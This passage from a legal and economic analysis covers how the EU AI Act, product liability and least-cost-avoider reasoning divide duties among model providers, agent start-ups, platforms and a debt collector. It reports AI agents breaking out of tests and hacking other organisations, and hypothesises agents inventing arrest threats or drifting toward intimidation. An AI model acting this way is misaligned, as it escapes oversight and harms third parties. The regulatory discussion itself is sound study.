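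The European Union's AI Act is the most developed law that divides duties by role, with separate duties for companies that train general-purpose models, companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them. The Act gives no company a general duty to build systems that obey the law. It also has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. An agent built on another company's model therefore falls under two sets of rules, one for the model and one for the system.

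### Knowledge, control and information

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* why one company can rarely manage an agent's risks alone. Model providers usually have more money and technical expertise, while companies further down the supply chain know more about how customers will use the agent. Some risks arise only when someone connects a model to particular tools and gives it particular permissions, so the model provider cannot foresee them all. Other risks, such as a model's tendency to reproduce private training data, are easier to fix once in the model than separately in every product.

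They also point to US experience with software security, where suppliers have sometimes passed risks on to users who could do little about them. A law that divides the duty according to what each party controls can prevent this, because the supplier keeps the part that only it can perform.

The drawback of a divided duty is that it depends on companies sharing information. Suppose the model provider finds in testing that the model invents a threat in one of every 500 messages to debtors who refuse to pay. If the start-up knows this, it can check messages to those debtors before they go out. If the provider doesn't share the figure, the start-up may sell an agent that seemed safe in the start-up's own smaller tests, and each company can plausibly blame the other.

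### Model providers: Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The duty to inform other companies matters most here, because the start-up could use the information to decide what to test and block. Providers of some open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties.

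Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois statutes. The Commission can designate other models, and can consider their autonomy and use of tools when deciding. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

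A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market or on society, and can spread widely through the companies that use the model. One false threat to one debtor is not a systemic risk. If the same fault appeared in products across Europe, someone could argue that it was a systemic risk, but the model provider would be the first to assess it.

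The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. More than a thousand people and organisations helped draft it over nine months. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and note that Meta refused to sign. They write that following the Code creates a presumption of compliance. But the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says in its preamble that the codes do not grant such a presumption, although providers may rely on them to show how they comply.

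Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. An appendix lists "lawlessness" among the model tendencies they should consider as possible sources of such risks, and describes it as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. This description is close to O'Keefe and colleagues' idea of a law-following AI, and it uses the same comparison with a human as the US state statutes.

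The Code treats a model's tendency toward lawlessness as a possible source of systemic risk, but it does not require signatories to eliminate it, and it leaves providers to choose and justify their safeguards. Its testing rules are more useful for a law-following duty, because providers must also test models with the tools and software they would have in practice. A model that answers legal questions correctly could still send an illegal message when it has an email tool and a target to meet.

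### System providers and deployers: Articles 9 to 17 and 26

The Act's main rules for AI systems apply only to high-risk systems. Articles 9 to 17 require the provider of such a system to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse (Article 9);
- use suitable data and check it for bias (Article 10);
- document the system and design it to keep logs (Articles 11 and 12);
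- give deployers instructions that describe its limits (Article 13);
- make effective human oversight possible (Article 14);
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15);
- have the system's compliance assessed and run a quality management system (Articles 16 and 17).

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for using the system, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the deployer finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider.

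If the collector's agent were high-risk, these rules would fit the example fairly well. In case A, the start-up would have to look for false threats before release and tell the collector about those it could not prevent. In case B, the collector controls the missing letter, and contact data without stop requests is arguably inadequate for the agent's purpose. In case C, the start-up would have to consider that some collectors will order threats. But Article 9 requires it only to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which may not require the agent to refuse reliably.

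### How a company changes role: Article 25

Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. If only the name has changed, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

Suppose the collector bought the start-up's agent to send reminders but now uses it to decide which people qualify for new loans. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the collector would become the provider and take on the duties in Articles 9 to 17. The start-up would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to help. Under the 2026 amendment, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures,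 and access for testing.

The start-up can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its agent into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably include such a statement in every contract. The exemption is fair if a customer ignores the statement, since the start-up never agreed to support the new use. But a statute requiring agents to obey the law should still make suppliers tell their customers about known failures, such as an agent inventing threats, whatever they have said about permitted uses.

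Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the companies that supply its parts. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus text expressly includes suppliers of AI models, so the start-up could demand more from the model provider than Article 53 guarantees, but only if its agent were high-risk.

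### Whether the debt collector's agent is high-risk

Suppose the same companies collect debts in an EU country that forbids the same conduct as the US statute does.

| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Article 53, and Article 55 if the model has systemic risk | EU AI Office |
| Start-up | Provider of an AI system | Articles 9 to 17 if the agent is high-risk; otherwise mainly the prohibitions and transparency rules | National authority |
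| Agent platform | Supplier of parts, with no separate role | Written agreement with the start-up if the agent is high-risk | National authority |
| Debt collector | Deployer | Article 26 if the agent is high-risk; otherwise mainly the prohibitions | National authority |

The Act treats the platform as one supplier among many, even though the platform has control over the agent. The platform would become a provider if it sold the agent under its own name.

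An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use can appear in Annex III, a list that covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes four uses under essential services, including credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but not debt collection. According to Arthur Cox, another law firm, this part of the Act does not make a system high-risk if its intended purpose matches no use on the list.

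An agent that only sends reminders and negotiates payment dates is therefore probably not high-risk. It could be high-risk if it also scored debtors' ability to repay, since that might count as assessing creditworthiness. It could also be high-risk if the collector worked for a welfare office, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to "reclaim" benefits. The start-up could not avoid the rules by putting the scoring in a separate component, because the Commission would treat combined systems as one, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

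Those guidelines matter most for agents that can do almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses, because the system would count as intended for those uses too. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the provider's examples or marketing promoted the uses it claimed to exclude. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may be hard to rebut.

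Oddly, the draft could make a general office agent high-risk because it was advertised for every task, including hiring, even when a collector used it only to write to debtors. The start-up's specialised debt agent would not be high-risk, although it might contact far more debtors. The Commission's approach makes sense for hiring or credit scoring, because it stops a provider from selling a product for a regulated use while disclaiming that use. It does little for areas of law that Annex III omits. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

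Even high-risk agents will not face most of these rules for some time. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the starting date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for regulated products and their safety components is now 2 August 2028. EU legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their supervisory bodies.

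A transitional rule softens the change further. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. This will probably help makers of physical products more than agent providers, who update their software often. The rule also gives agent providers a reason to postpone major changes, including some that might make an agent safer.

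### Illegal acts the Act reaches indirectly

Some rules apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. Article 50 requires providers to design any system that deals directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. A debtor would therefore know that software wrote the threat, but would find it just as frightening.

Two of the prohibitions in Article 5 cover harmful manipulation by AI and the use of AI to exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those caused by their economic situation. The European Commission says that agent providers may need to build in safeguards to comply. The collector in case C arguably breaks both rules if it uses false threats to frighten poor debtors into payments that leave them without money for rent. Case A is harder, because the rule on manipulation covers "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques and nobody planned the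 threat. Both prohibitions also require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, so a threat that a debtor ignored might fall outside them.

The Act's rules on data and bias for high-risk systems can prevent some illegal discrimination. The duty to report serious incidents also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include privacy and equality law. If a hiring agent illegally rejected older applicants, its provider might have to report this to the authorities. The Act would help regulators discover a violation of another law, even though it does not require the agent to obey that law.

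A prohibition added in 2026 comes much closer to a law-following duty. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban divides responsibility between provider and deployer. A provider may not sell a system intended to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system to make the material.

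The Omnibus lists refusal training, output filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try simple workarounds. EU law already requires providers to take reasonable steps to make their systems refuse this one category of illegal conduct.

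A legislature could use the same structure for other illegal acts, such as false threats of arrest. In case C the collector would break the rule by ordering the threats, and the start-up would break it by selling an agent with no reasonable safeguard against such orders. In case A the start-up would break the rule if the agent repeatedly invented threats that reasonable safeguards would have stopped. The collector would not break it, because it never meant to threaten anyone, but it would still be liable for the threats under consumer law.

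The rule also offers a partial answer to case B. Whether a sexual image is illegal can depend on the subject's consent, which the system cannot determine from the image. A system intended to make such images must therefore have a reliable way to collect and prove consent. Similarly, a statute could require a debt collection agent to check for stop requests before it writes to anyone, though the collector would still have to enter those requests.

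The new ban binds providers of AI systems, so a company that only licenses a model to others falls outside it. It also concerns material that most people can recognise, whereas the legality of a threat to sue is often less clear. A similar ban would work best for a short list of serious, well-defined violations.

### Who enforces the Act against whom

National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises an AI system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and some systems supplied by financial institutions or law enforcement. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

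In the example, the AI Office would supervise the model provider and a national authority would supervise the start-up. If the model provider sold its own debt collection agent, the AI Office would supervise that product too. The national authority would supervise the collector whichever agent it bought. An investigation of one illegal message could therefore involve two regulators, one with access to the model provider's tests and the other with access to the collector's files.

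Article 75a, which the Omnibus added, gives the AI Office powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can demand documents, inspect business premises in the EU, order a company to give it access to an AI system and require the company to keep relevant data. A national authority can ask the Office to look into a suspected breach, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. Other new articles let the Office accept binding promises from a company, impose fines and add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover.

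People harmed by a breach can complain to the authorities, but the Act gives them no right to sue over it. Enforcement therefore depends on public staff, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that there are enough. The AI Office reportedly had 125 employees across all its work in late 2025. The independent experts who led drafting of the Code proposed 100 for the office's AI safety unit alone. Senior technical staff at the office earned the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Enforcing a law-following duty would require experts in consumer, employment and other law as well as engineers, although existing regulators in those fields could supply some of that knowledge.

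The first formal cases may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information from both companies and is assessing their replies. A breach could cost either company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales.

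The main legal question is whether the Act applies to internal testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act's rules cover these incidents. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A company would find it harder to rely on the exemption if it was testing a model it had already released.

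If the Commission wins on this point, a model provider's duties would extend to illegal acts by agents that no customer had used. But the charge would concern how the company managed the risk of hacking, so a provider that had assessed that risk carefully and taken sound precautions might not be in breach, even though its agent broke the law.

### Regulating models and systems when the risk lies in their use

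Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act regulates "artifacts", meaning individual models and systems, as if their risks were fixed when they reached the market. The Act sorts models largely by the computation used to train them and systems by their intended purpose. An agent's risks also depend on its tools, its permissions and the setting in which it works. If the start-up gave its agent access to debtors' stored card details, the agent could take payments nobody had authorised. Yet its legal category might not change, because the model's training would be the same and the agent's purpose would still be debt collection.

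Classification is difficult even without such changes. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not clearly classify nearly 40 per cent of them. The study dates from 2023, before the Act's text was final, so the figure may now be lower. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that the developer-based laws in California and New York avoid part of this problem but miss smaller companies.

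Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reply in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the lack of a legal definition of "agent" is deliberate, because a definition based on current technology would need constant revision. The Act's definition of an AI system already covers software that acts with varying autonomy and affects its surroundings. They also argue that the provider's most basic task is to list every external action its agent can take, along with the agent's data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

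This answers the claim that the Act overlooks agents, but not the concern that its strictest rules apply to the wrong agents. Their inventory suggests a better test for when a law-following duty should apply. A statute could cover any commercial agent that can message strangers, spend money or change other people's records without approval for each action. The debt collector's agent would qualify, and so would the same start-up's agent if it later gained access to card details.

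Agents can also change after release without anyone redesigning them, which Nannini and colleagues call behavioural drift. An agent with a memory might learn that debtors pay sooner after stern messages and gradually begin to hint at arrest. Under the Act, an unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance can be a "substantial modification", which may require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its drift is untraceable.

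That strict conclusion still allows agents that learn. A provider can decide in advance what an agent may remember, record changes in its behaviour and regularly repeat the tests the agent passed before release. The start-up could run the same 1,000 imaginary conversations with debtors every week and suspend the agent if it began to make threats. Such tests cost money and will miss rare changes, but they give the companies a way to find out whether the model provider caused the drift by updating the model, the start-up by changing the instructions, or the collector by rewarding quick payments.

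### The many-hands problem

When many people contribute to a harmful result, it may be hard to hold any of them responsible. Philosophers and lawyers call this the many-hands problem, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not solve it. The Act expects companies further down the chain to manage risks using information from the companies above them. But the information that Article 53 requires may be too general for the start-up to predict or control what the agent does. After an incident, each company may hold only part of the evidence. The collector has the complaint, the platform has the log and the model provider knows how the model behaved in tests.

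For example, Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in human oversight measures or to specify measures for the deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues say that Article 26 does not clearly require the deployer to carry out those measures. They may overstate this gap, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26 refers to their freedom to organise their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures, which assumes that they will implement them. Even so, a law-following statute should state the duty directly. If the start-up specifies that an employee must approve every message about legal consequences, the collector should have to assign someone to do it.

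The amended Article 25 addresses part of the criticism by requiring more specific help and technical access. But it applies only when a system is or becomes high-risk. The companies behind an ordinary debt collection agent would still depend on Article 53 and their contracts.

Agents also don't fit neatly into the Act's supply chain, which runs from the model to the system to the deployer. One company may hold several positions in that chain, and an agent may choose its own suppliers while it works. Suppose the start-up's agent finds another company's agent online and hires it to trace a debtor who has moved, and the second agent gets the address illegally. The start-up never chose that supplier or made an agreement with it, and the collector may not know it exists.

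A legislature could preserve the line of responsibility by making the start-up answer for which outside agents its product may use. The start-up could approve a list, or require every outside agent to carry an ID that names a responsible company. Either rule would make the agent less flexible, but the collector would no longer use suppliers that nobody had checked. Gardhouse and colleagues also propose that the AI Office or another central body combine the information that companies already report. That body might then notice that agents from several start-ups had used the same illegal tracing service.

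### Compensation from any liable company

When several companies may be responsible for a harmful product, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive sets out which of them a victim can claim against. It will apply, through each member country's own law, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly treats software as a product. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A company that supplies a defective component can also be liable, so a claim over a faulty agent could reach the model provider.

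If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. For example, if a court finds both the start-up and the model provider liable for €30,000 and the start-up is bankrupt, the victim can collect all €30,000 from the model provider. The model provider can then try to recover a share from the start-up, but the victim does not have to wait for the companies to settle who was more to blame. A company also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.

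The victim still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The Directive makes this easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts must also presume a defect if a product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules might therefore help a victim win compensation, although the Act gives her no right to sue.

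The Directive is aimed at companies that make, modify, import or distribute products, so it does not normally cover deployers. The debtor in case A would have to sue the collector under other laws. More importantly, the Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss. If the false threat caused the debtor a diagnosed anxiety disorder, she could seek compensation from the start-up or the model provider. If it only led her to pay €1,000 she did not owe, she would have to rely on national law to recover the money.

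## Who can prevent a violation at the lowest cost

When several companies could each have prevented a violation, lawmakers and courts have to decide how much prevention to demand from each. Economists who study accidents usually recommend putting the cost of a harm on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and nobody has to pay for a more expensive precaution.

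### The principle and its use for AI

The idea comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them as much as it fairly can. A precaution that costs $100 and prevents $60 of harm, for example, leaves society $40 worse off.

Calabresi and Hirschoff built a test for strict liability on this idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). Under the Learned Hand test for negligence, a court has to decide whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, the company pays for whatever harm occurs, so it has to make that calculation, and the court only has to decide which company should be liable.

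Curl and Rozenshtein think the principle is a useful starting point for AI, but they expect disagreement about who the least-cost avoider is. In their example, an AI system gives a user plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company that built the product could have added a warning, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. They suggest looking to the developer and the company that built the product for unpredictable failures like this, and to the end user for deliberate misuse.

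In the debt collection example, this would make the model provider and the start-up responsible for case A, where the agent invents a threat of arrest. The collector would be responsible for case C, where the collector orders the threats. Case B, where the agent writes to a debtor who has asked the collector to stop, fits neither category because the agent does not malfunction and nobody means to break the law.

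*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A company that controls a risk, can foresee it and has the skill to deal with it can usually prevent it cheaply, so those three criteria often point to the same company as Calabresi's test. Benefit can point to a different company, because the collector profits from the agent's work and it may be fair to make it pay even if another company could have prevented the harm for less.

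### The formula, and case A in figures

*Liability for Accidents* (2005), by the economist Steven Shavell, gives the standard formula for accidents that two parties can help to prevent. One party spends x on care, the other spends y, and p(x, y) is the probability of an accident that causes harm h. The goal is to minimise the total cost of care plus expected harm, x + y + p(x, y)h.

An AI supply chain has one model provider and many deployers. Let n be the number of deployers, x the provider's spending and y the spending of each deployer. Let p be the expected number of violations per deployer in a year, and h the harm that each violation causes. If the deployers are all alike, the total to minimise is

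x + ny + nh·p(x, y)

The provider pays x once, but its spending lowers p for every deployer, so it should spend more when more deployers share its model. It should stop when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm across all n deployers, or −nh·∂p/∂x = 1. Each deployer should stop when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm in its own business, or −h·∂p/∂y = 1.

This example uses invented figures for case A. Suppose 1,000 collectors use agents built on one model. Each agent makes 100 false threats a year, and each threat does $500 of harm. The provider can spend $5 million a year on a fix in the model that removes 90 per cent of the threats. Each collector can spend $20,000 a year on a filter that removes 95 per cent. If the provider and the collectors both act, the filters catch 95 per cent of the threats that remain after the fix.

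| Precaution | Total yearly cost with 1,000 collectors | Total yearly cost with 100 collectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $5 million |
| Fix in the model | $10 million | $5.5 million |
| Filter at every collector | $22.5 million | $2.25 million |
| Both | $25.25 million | $7.025 million |

With 1,000 collectors, the fix alone is the cheapest option. It leaves 10,000 threats a year, twice as many as the filters would, but costs a quarter as much. Adding the filters would cost $20 million and prevent only $4.75 million of harm, so a statute that required every company to take every available precaution would waste $15.25 million a year.

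With 100 collectors, the filters are cheapest, because the fix costs $5 million however few collectors use the model. The two measures cost the same in total at about 286 collectors. The formula is a better guide to who should prevent a violation than to whether anyone should. With only 100 collectors, the fix is worse than doing nothing, so if no filter existed, tolerating 10,000 false threats a year would be the best option under the formula, even though the debt collection statute forbids every one of them.

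Looking for a single least-cost avoider can also mislead because, as Shavell points out, it assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone by taking a fixed amount of care. When each precaution is only partly effective, it may be best for both parties to act. With 10,000 collectors and a filter that cost only $3,000, the total cost would be $55 million with either measure alone and $37.5 million with both.

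The table leaves out the start-ups, which may be able to prevent the harm at an even lower cost. Suppose 20 start-ups sell all the agents to the 1,000 collectors, and each can build the filter into its product for $100,000 a year. The filters would cost $2 million and leave $2.5 million of harm, a total of $4.5 million. Fixing the model as well would cost $5 million and prevent only another $2.25 million of harm among debtors, so it would be worthwhile only if it also prevented at least $2.75 million of harm in other trades. It might, since a model that invents threats against debtors may also invent them against tenants.

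Finally, the cost of the fix should include the cost of lawful messages that a more cautious model refuses to write. Suppose each of the 1,000 collectors sends 20,000 lawful messages a year, and each wrongly refused message costs $10 in staff time. If the fix blocked 1 per cent of these messages, it would add $2 million to the total, and the fix would still cost less than the collectors' filters. Blocking 10 per cent would add $20 million and make the fix more expensive than the filters.

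### Cases B and C

In case B, the provider cannot reduce violations by spending more on training, because the model never receives the debtor's letter. The provider could prevent the reminder only if every collector sent it their correspondence with debtors. That would cost far more than having the collector's own employee record the request, and it would give debtors' private letters to another company.

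In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe the same division of knowledge in AI supply chains generally. They would keep the regulated business primarily responsible, but adjust each supplier's responsibility to its knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

The start-up's check for stop requests and the collector's up-to-date list are also useless without each other, so it makes no sense to ask which company could have prevented the violation more cheaply. The law should require both precautions if together they cost less than the harm they would prevent.

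The collector in case C can prevent the violation at no cost by not giving the order. It would lose the money the threats bring in, but the law has no reason to protect that income. A sanction on the collector is therefore the cheapest remedy, provided it is large enough. Shavell shows that if courts catch a wrongdoer with probability q, damages for a harm h should be h/q, so that the expected payment equals the harm. If only one threat in 20 led to a successful claim, damages for a $500 harm would have to be $10,000.

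The caps in the US debt collection statute rule out damages on that scale for most victims of a mass campaign. The alternative is to catch more offenders. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research which found that the certainty of punishment deters crime far more than its severity. For case C, this suggests that requiring agent platforms to keep reliable logs may achieve more than raising the fines on collectors.

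### Violations that need context to recognise

Curl and Rozenshtein also suggest that measures early in the supply chain often suit harms that people can recognise without knowing how someone is using the AI, while later measures often suit harms that depend on context.

One way to divide the AI supply chain puts chips, cloud computing and data upstream, and model developers downstream. That division is useful for decisions about export controls but not for a law-following duty, because a chip maker cannot tell whether a model is writing a threat or something harmless. For that duty, it is more useful to draw the line between the model provider and the companies downstream of it.

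| Violation | What makes it illegal | Company with the necessary facts |
|---|---|---|
| A sexual image of a child | The image itself | Any company that can see the request or the result |
| A threat of arrest over an unpaid consumer debt | Nearly always the wording alone | Any company that can see the message |
| A threat to sue over a debt | The age of the debt, or whether the collector really intends to sue | The collector |
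| A reminder after a stop request | The debtor's letter | The collector |
| Hiring software that disadvantages older applicants | A pattern across many decisions | The agent provider |

The rule works well for the image and the reminder, but it fails for the hiring software. Whether that software violates the law depends on context, and an employer that sees only its own few decisions may have less of that context than its supplier, as *Mobley v. Workday* suggests. The supplier is therefore best placed to detect a violation.

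A dishonest customer can also supply false context. If the collector in case C tells the agent that a court has already issued a warrant, a threat of arrest may look like an accurate warning. The model provider can train its model to be suspicious of such claims, but it cannot check them without access to court records. The more easily a customer can deceive the model, the more the law has to rely on punishing the customer.

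Also, a party that can recognise a violation may not be able to prevent it cheaply. A model provider can recognise a false threat of arrest whether 100 or 1,000 collectors use its model, but the collectors' filters cost less when there are only 100.

Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge that few harms can be recognized without context, and that companies further down the chain may lack the resources or incentives to monitor how people use AI. A legislature can reduce both problems by requiring companies to share information, though it should weigh the cost and the loss of privacy. For example, if the start-up's software shows the model any stop request before it writes the reminder, the model can refuse to send it.

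### Companies that cannot pay

Liability gives the least-cost avoider a reason to take precautions only if that party can pay for the harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed what happens when it cannot. A company with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because it loses everything either way. It may therefore take too little care, or enter a risky business that it would avoid if it had to pay in full.

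In the market with 100 collectors, a wealthy collector would install the $20,000 filter because it would cut the claims against the collector from $50,000 a year to $2,500. Under strict liability, a collector would gain from the filter only if its assets exceeded $22,500, the price of the filter plus the remaining claims. A poorer collector would do at least as well by skipping the filter and going bankrupt.

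Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. With these figures, negligence lowers the threshold only to $20,000. The difference would be larger if more threats got past the filter, because a strictly liable collector would have to pay for them.

Poor companies also have little reason to insure themselves. If the company with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. A legislature could require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they use agents. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such rules can exclude people whose activity is worth having. A small collector with careful staff might do little harm and still fall short of the minimum. Compulsory insurance excludes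 fewer companies but, as with the collector's monitoring tool, may do little to improve their conduct.

An ex ante duty avoids part of the problem. If the law forbids collectors from using an agent without a filter, a regulator can stop the agent before it harms anyone, regardless of the collector's assets. But the regulator must first find the collector, which is easier where collectors need a licence.

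### Gatekeepers

Another remedy is to make a second company liable if it has some control over the one that cannot pay. Shavell gives the example of a large contractor that is liable for accidents caused by a small subcontractor, and so has a reason to choose careful subcontractors and supervise them. The start-up and the agent platform could similarly check collectors before supplying an agent and suspend those that misuse it.

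In case C, such a rule would be a form of gatekeeper liability. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit and were not the main beneficiaries of, but might have been able to prevent. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A company that wants to publish false accounts may need an accountant's signature, so an honest accountant can stop the fraud by refusing to sign.

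A model provider can prevent a debt collector's illegal threats by refusing to write them only if the collector cannot get them written elsewhere. Suppose four of five providers screen for illegal orders and the fifth does not. A collector that wants to threaten debtors will use the fifth, while the other four pay for screening that does little to stop the threats. Gatekeeper duties therefore have to cover nearly all the suppliers a wrongdoer could use. Screening has more effect on impulsive or half-informed customers, who may drop the idea when the agent refuses and explains why.

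Gatekeepers also acquire power over their customers. *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of firms that the law requires to police other businesses, explains that they must reserve a contractual right to inspect those businesses and then pressure or punish violators. This helps regulators with few staff, but a badly designed system gives private firms unaccountable power. A start-up that feared liability might cut off a collector after one unfounded complaint. A statute could limit this risk by requiring the start-up to give reasons and by letting the collector appeal to the regulator.

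Gatekeeper liability should add to the collector's own liability, not replace it. If the start-up alone had to pay, the collector could order threats at no risk and switch suppliers if its supplier noticed.

### Sharing liability among companies

Curl and Rozenshtein suggest joint and several liability across the production chain for harms that are wrong in any context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A victim could then recover the full amount from any liable company, as under the EU's product liability rules. The effect on prevention depends on how the companies divide the damages among themselves afterwards.

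Shavell shows that strict liability gives companies too little reason to take care if they act separately and split the damages. In the market with 1,000 collectors, the $5 million fix prevents $45 million of harm. If the provider bore only a tenth of the damages, the fix would save it $4.5 million, so it would not pay for the fix.

A negligence rule can solve this problem. Suppose courts decide that reasonable care requires the provider to fix the model but does not require the collectors to install filters. If the provider neglected the fix, it would owe the whole $50 million, because nobody else would be at fault. It would therefore spend the $5 million to fix the model.

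The solution requires courts to know a great deal. Under strict liability they need to measure only the harm, but under negligence they also need to know what each company did and what it should have done. To set the standard for the provider, a court would have to know how well the fix works, what filters cost and how much one adds to the other. Published failure rates would help. However, research cited by O'Keefe and colleagues in the proceedings of the Cambridge workshop found that jurors give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. If no provider had yet fixed its model, a jury might excuse them all.

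Another weakness of negligence is that a careful company pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so the price of an agent would not reflect the 10,000 false threats that remain after the fix. Shavell shows that people then engage in a risky activity too much, even if they do it carefully. Strict liability would add the cost of those threats to the price of the agent, so some collectors would use agents less.

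Companies in a supply chain could also bargain over precautions, because they have contracts with one another. Injurers who act together take the right amount of care under strict liability, because together they bear all the harm. 1,000 collectors could each pay the provider $5,000 to fix its model and each avoid $45,000 of claims, but each would prefer to let the other 999 pay. The start-ups could negotiate more easily, because there are only 20 of them.

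### When the AI itself behaved reasonably

The legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn has proposed a standard of care with two parts, one for the AI system and one for its developer. As O'Keefe and colleagues summarise it, the more reasonably the AI behaved, the less care the developer would have to take.

This works well in the debt collection example if courts judge the agent by the facts it had. The agent in case B behaved reasonably, so the model provider would face a lower standard and the outcome would depend on the collector's records. The agents in cases A and C behaved unreasonably, so the provider would have to show that it had taken full care. If the collector in case C had deceived the agent with a false warrant, the provider would again face a lower standard.

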